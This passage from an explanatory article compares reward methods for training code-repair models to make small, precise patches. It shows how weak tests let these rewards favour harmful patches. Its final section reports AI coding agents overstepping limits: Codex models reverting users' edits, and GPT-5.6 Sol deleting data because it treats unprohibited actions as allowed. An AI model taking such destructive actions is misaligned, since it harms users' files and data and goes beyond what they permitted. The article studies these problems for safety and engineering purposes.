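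When given repositories that already contained the fix, the trained 27B model broke 8.9% of them, compared with 11.0% for the untrained model and 13.1% for the version trained on tests alone. The researchers trained the 27B model only once with each method, so some of these gaps could be due to chance.

All of PreciseCoder's training programs contained bugs, so its restraint on correct code is a side effect. On correct programs, the trained 9B model used all 16,384 of its reasoning tokens 99% of the time. It kept proposing bugs and rejecting them, and repeated its most common sentence 195 times on average. It seems to have left code alone partly because it ran out of tokens before accepting any of the bugs it proposed.

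Simpler methods can also make a model less likely to change correct code. With the "abstain or fix" prompt, the untrained 27B model left 75.5% of correct programs unchanged, compared with 45.8% for PreciseCoder without the prompt. PreciseCoder with the prompt left 80.4% unchanged. Zhan and colleagues also added correct programs to the test-only training and rewarded the model for returning them unchanged. The 9B model then left 71.8% of correct programs unchanged, but it repaired slightly fewer broken ones than with tests alone (61.3% against 63.9%).

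### Giving the trained model's reasoning to a larger model

Few developers can retrain a commercial model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhan and colleagues therefore had the trained 9B model reason about each broken program and pasted its reasoning into the request to Sol. Sol's edit precision rose from 61.5% to 66.1% and its pass rate from 86.1% to 87.3%, while its average edit fell from 4.1 lines to 3.6. Qwen3.8-Max's precision rose more, by 12.4 points, but its pass rate fell by 0.7 points.

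To test whether any reasoning would help, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B the reasoning of several 9B models. The untrained model's reasoning raised precision by only 2.6 points and lowered the pass rate by 7.4 points. Reasoning from three separately trained PreciseCoder models raised precision by an average of 10.1 points. EA-GRPO's reasoning raised it by 11.1 points, so the benefit does not depend on PreciseCoder's reward.

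It is less clear how the text helps the larger models. Zhan and colleagues suggest that it helps by identifying the faulty line and weighing whether each edit is worth making. Identifying the line cannot be the whole explanation, because the 9B model trained on tests alone quoted every faulty line on 78% of the tasks, compared with 71% for PreciseCoder, yet its reasoning helped less. PreciseCoder's reasoning was more tentative and almost never argued that a bug must exist because the prompt mentioned one.

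### How the rewards would treat the coupon patches

A size penalty can reward the wrong repair when the tests are weak. For example, all the patches for the shop's coupon crash pass the shop's three tests, including patch B, which turns off all discounts.

The table shows the results of applying the two published formulas to these patches, with A as the reference. In these calculations, the checkout program is treated as a single text of 49 tokens, D's extra lines are assumed to contain 80 tokens, and PDB's matching rules are applied with no tolerance for longer repairs.

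| Patch | Valid coupons still work | Size penalty (0.1 − *e*) | PreciseCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: `RATES.get(coupon, 0)` on line 3 | Yes | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| D: A plus eleven lines | Yes | −0.43 | 0.72 |
| B: `if False:` on line 6 | No | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| `return 0` on line 3 | No | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| `if coupon in RATES:` on line 6 | Yes | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Under the size penalty, patch B gets almost twice the reward of the correct repair, because its excess is negative and the published formula has no lower limit on *e*. Patch D, which keeps the discounts, gets a lower reward than a patch that fails the tests. EA-GRPO counts lines, so it would score A and B equally, and would score B above any correct repair that needed two lines.

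PreciseCoder has the same weakness as PDB's scores, which depend on where the edit is. So the harmful `return 0` gets a full score, but the correct patch in the last row does not.

A fourth test with a valid coupon would solve most of this. The programs used in training had better tests than the shop does, which may be why the size penalty did not lower pass rates. A developer who trains a model on a company's own code should therefore check the tests before choosing a reward.

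A reference patch can also be too narrow. For example, it may fix only the checkout when receipts and refunds have the same fault. PreciseCoder then gives 1.00 to a repair of the checkout alone and 0.83 to a repair of all three places. A model trained on many such examples could learn to leave the same bug in place elsewhere.

A size penalty may also discourage useful deletions. Removing 20 obsolete lines is a larger edit than adding a two-line guard around them, so a model that already tends to keep old code could become more reluctant to delete it. The pilot that added deletion examples to a model's training data pushed toward more deletion.

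### How strong the evidence is

Each group found that its own method was the best. PAFT beat AdaPatcher; Zhu, Lim and Kan's reinforcement learning beat AdaPatcher's style of training; and PreciseCoder beat EA-GRPO and a rebuilt version of RECAP, the system that shortens finished patches. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so small differences in results are weak evidence that one method is better.

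The experiments show that a model can learn to make smaller repairs with little loss in pass rate, whichever of these rewards a developer picks. Zhan and colleagues, who had no stake in EA-GRPO's success, found that the 4B model changed an average of 3.7 lines per edit when trained with EA-GRPO, compared with 13.8 when trained on tests alone. Its pass rate was less than two points lower with EA-GRPO.

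Most of the training bugs were small and artificial, though PAFT's training repairs were more varied. Several of the methods also did well on real projects or real Java bugs, but every model had a low pass rate on the Java bugs. The trained models had 3 to 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest commercial systems.

Most of these methods also need a known good repair for each training program. Zhan and colleagues suggest using developers' patches or, if none are available, a model's own repair that passes the tests. Using the model's repair could bring back the original problem, since it may be too long or remove a feature. EA-GRPO doesn't need a reference repair, but it can't distinguish a short repair in the right place from one in the wrong place.

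### Training against destructive actions

Rewarding short patches does not teach an agent to leave a user's files and data alone. Reverting someone else's edits can make the final diff shorter. OpenAI describes separate training for this problem in its system cards, the documents it publishes with a model to explain the model's risks and safety measures.

In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy data. It had found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits, and it rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for not reverting them. It also added instructions to the Codex harness.

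This reward needs no reference patch because the training setup records which edits are the user's. But it covers only one kind of harm. An agent that has learned not to revert a user's edits may still delete a database.

According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Codex not only to rerun tests until they pass, but also to follow instructions precisely and match people's preferences for style and pull requests. This could favour short patches if the people whose preferences OpenAI used liked them.

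Later models still took destructive actions. In OpenAI's internal simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively at a rate of 0.019%, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, cited in Vaughan, 2026, *The Agentic Blast Radius*). Behavior this rare doesn't show up reliably in a few hundred test runs, but it matters for a product that handles millions of tasks.

According to the card, as Vaughan quotes it, this was partly because Sol treated actions as allowed unless the user had clearly prohibited them. Stating the limits in the request may counter that tendency, as it did in some of Qu and colleagues' scenarios.
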